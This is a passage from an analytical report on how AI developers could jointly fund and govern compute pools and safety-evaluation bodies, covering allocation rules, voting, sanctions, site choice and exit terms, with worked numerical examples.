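| Equal shares for those releasing | 150 units | 1,500 |
| Queue | 200 units, or none if it comes fourth | 1,800 if it comes fourth, otherwise 1,400 |
| Price | No units, but 100 in cash | 1,800 |
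| Safety tests first | 150 units, including all 50 it needs for tests | 1,500 |

Equal shares are simple, and with them each member's 30-day job takes 40 days. Small contributors get less if shares depend on contributions instead. If the smallest member could contribute only 50 units, it would get about 79 of the 200 it needs.

If the members queue, three finish on time and the fourth waits a month. If the order is random, the smallest member has a one-in-four chance of being last. But a large company with several projects can book slots early and cancel later, so the pool would have to charge for cancellations.

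Selling the time puts it to its most valuable use but can leave the smallest member worse off. A buyer can outbid that member by paying just above 1 per unit. If all six members share the 600 in proceeds equally, the smallest member gets 100, less than the 150 units would have been worth to it. If only the four members that wanted time share the proceeds, it gets 150, and nobody is worse off than if the time had been split equally. But then a member with no release planned has a reason to claim to have one. The operator would have to check release dates and, for antitrust reasons, keep them from the other members.

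Giving safety tests priority protects the work that a rushed developer is most likely to cut. In the table, each of the four members needs 50 units for tests, and they split the remaining 400 equally. If the three large members each relabel another 50 units of ordinary work as tests, the smallest member's total falls from 150 units to about 113. A cap of 50 protected units per member would prevent this, and the pool could sell the rest.

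### The Oxford plan

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford University's AI governance initiative and other institutions, proposes a compute pool shared by the governments of "AI bridge powers". These are countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China alone. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It also estimates that a leading training run, which cost about $0.5 billion in 2025, will cost $6.6 billion by 2028.

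The economic case for pooling is strongest for training. A model costs the same to train however many countries use it, so each new member reduces what the others pay. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues want a few core sites, fewer than there are members. Members could contribute money, computing, data or talent, and their access would depend on how much they gave. Governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it. This is closer to CERN than to ITER, where each member insisted on making its own parts. But a government without a site may struggle to justify its spending at home, and there is no obvious way to decide how much computing time a member should get for lending a researcher.

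The proposal also depended on five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU has since planned smaller ones and fallen behind schedule. The proposal doesn't settle who gets the machines when several members need them at once, how to pay the places that host them, or what members may take when they leave.

### Starting and funding a coalition

With an entry threshold, nobody has to pay until enough parties have joined. In the evaluation pool with private results, the first two members would lose money if no one followed, and a threshold of three removes that risk. Any three developers should be able to meet the threshold, because if the agreement required a particular developer to join, that developer could block the rest, as nine states still do with the test-ban treaty. But if results are public, a threshold of three will probably produce exactly three members.

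Staged funding protects members against hold-up. If each member pays its 100 in four equal instalments, a quarrel after the first puts only 25 of its money at risk. But each instalment also gives members another chance to refuse to pay. Even if each payment has a 99% chance of being made, all 24 payments from six members will arrive only 79% of the time. Members could instead pay the full amount to a trustee at the start, and the trustee could release it as builders reach each milestone. Paying up front ties up cash, which is hardest on the smallest member.

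### Votes, test leaders and a neutral operator

With majority voting, fewer members have to approve each proposal. If each of six members independently has a 90% chance of approving a proposal, all six will approve it 53% of the time, but a majority of at least four will do so 98% of the time. However, four members could vote to make the other two pay. To guard against this, the agreement could still require unanimity to raise contributions or change the exit terms, and let a majority decide everything else.

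Rotating the leadership of tests addresses the complaint that some members only supply labour. Each leader learns to design a whole test and can choose risks that the others have neglected. But if the methods change with the leader, scores from different rounds won't be comparable. With quarterly rounds, each developer would also lead only once every 18 months and could forget much of what it learned in between. It would be better to let leaders choose the questions while permanent staff run the software, keep the logs and retest the same reference model in every round.

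Those staff need an employer that no member controls. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founders. A tester paid from the fund would have less reason to please the company it tests, although it would still depend on the group for money. If the fund hired only one operator, members would have no alternative if that operator leaked their secrets or did poor work. Hiring two would help with both problems but make scores harder to compare.

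SAFA could become such an operator. Some in its working group want to add tests to those CAISI already runs, but the group hasn't decided how to divide the work, according to The Information's reporting as relayed in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Meta and many developers of open models are not expected in the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later. These developers would have good reason to ask for a vote before the rules are final.

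### Penalties short of expulsion

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without destroying them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the eight principles Ostrom found in these communities. The communities set clear limits on who could use the resource, matched use to contributions and local conditions, and gave users a say in the rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and users could settle disputes at little expense. Outside authorities let the communities organise, and larger systems had several levels of management.

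Garrido-Merchán's review rates graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small, among the least developed features of shared AI projects. Often the only penalty is exclusion. A group of hospitals that trains a model together, for example, may have no other response to a member that sends corrupted updates. The ratings are the author's own judgment rather than a measurement, but the same problem arises in the evaluation pool. Expelling one of six members cuts each remaining member's gain from 14 to 10, so they will be tempted to forgive a violation, whereas imposing a fine would not reduce their gain.

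Small penalties also limit the damage from mistakes. If monitors wrongly accuse an honest member in 10% of rounds, a rule that expels members at the first offence will remove it after an average of 10 rounds, compared with 30 if the rule waits for a third offence. But a developer gains 6 by skipping a payment, so a first fine of 2 still leaves it 4 better off. The fine therefore has to rise quickly, and members have to remember past offences.

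Experiments give mixed evidence on weak penalties. Cardenas (2000) found that people who faced a modestly enforced government rule on environmental quality became more self-interested and ended up worse off than people without one. But Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that even deposits too small to deter cheating helped a group cooperate. The results may differ because the deposits were part of an agreement among the participants, while the rule came from outside.

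Enforcement also has to be paid for, and McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided less of the shared benefit when members could cheat and had to finance their own enforcement. If enforcement cost each developer 3 in the example, a coalition would need four members instead of three to make paying worthwhile.

Ostrom's principles may also apply less well to AI developers. Small penalties work best on members who expect to stay. A farmer usually can't move an irrigated field to another valley, but an AI developer can leave a pool and rent machines from someone else.

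### Several sites, and fixed terms for leaving

A compute pool can protect itself against a local veto by holding options on several sites. Suppose each site independently has a 50% chance of opening on time, opening on time is worth 100, and each option costs 5. A second site adds 25 to the expected value, a third 12.5, a fourth 6.25 and a fifth about 3. The fifth adds less than it costs, so the pool should hold four. The sites should be in different states, because a freeze like the one in Texas could block every site in the same state.

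Payments to the host town give residents a share of the gain. A yearly payment tied to the centre's revenue is probably better than a lump sum, because it gives the town a reason to keep the centre open and doesn't require trust in a promise about the distant future. But payments appeal most to poor places, which may accept harm that richer ones would refuse. Members will also favour sites they already own, so they should agree on how to rank sites before anyone proposes one. Otherwise, they may repeat the arguments that slowed CERN's second laboratory and Stargate.

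Fixed exit terms matter because one member's departure can hurt the others. If a member withdraws its 100 units, the remaining five have 500, which is too little for three releases, and shortages would occur in 21% of months instead of 10%. A year's notice would give the others time to replace the machines. The contract should also set the price for buying the departing member's share, so that neither side can use the departure to extract better terms.

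A fixed exit price can be wrong, though. If the contract writes the machines down evenly over five years, a member that leaves after two gets back 60% of what it paid. If a new chip has cut the machines' value to 30% of their original price by then, every member will want to leave at 60% before the others do. An independent valuation at the time of exit would prevent this rush, but members would be less certain in advance how much they would get back.

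### When to choose a lease, a contractor or a regulator

Renting is better for a developer that needs a lot of computing only occasionally, or needs it immediately. If a unit of the pool's computing costs 1 a month, a member that releases a model every three months pays 300 per release and gets 200 units. Renting 200 units would cost between 800 and 1,400 at the markup Anthropic seems to pay SpaceX, which is roughly four to seven times an owner's cost, so the pool is much cheaper if it opens on time. A developer with one release a year would pay the pool 1,200 for the same 200 units and might as well rent. Governments that want independence from foreign companies have a different reason to build, and Abecassis and colleagues advise them to rent as little as possible.

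A contractor is enough when a test mainly benefits the company that pays for it. If a test costs 10 and is worth 12 to the developer whose model it checks, the developer will buy it without a coalition. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor in this way. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims and add expertise it lacks (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). A pool is worth the extra effort when developers also want common methods, comparable scores or terms that no single client dictates.

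Only a regulator can bind a company that refuses to join, and a law is the safest way to stop several rivals from releasing dangerous models. Six developers that agreed to wait could still lose customers to a seventh that didn't. But a voluntary government scheme may not do much better than a private one. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't know enough about the reviews to volunteer for them.
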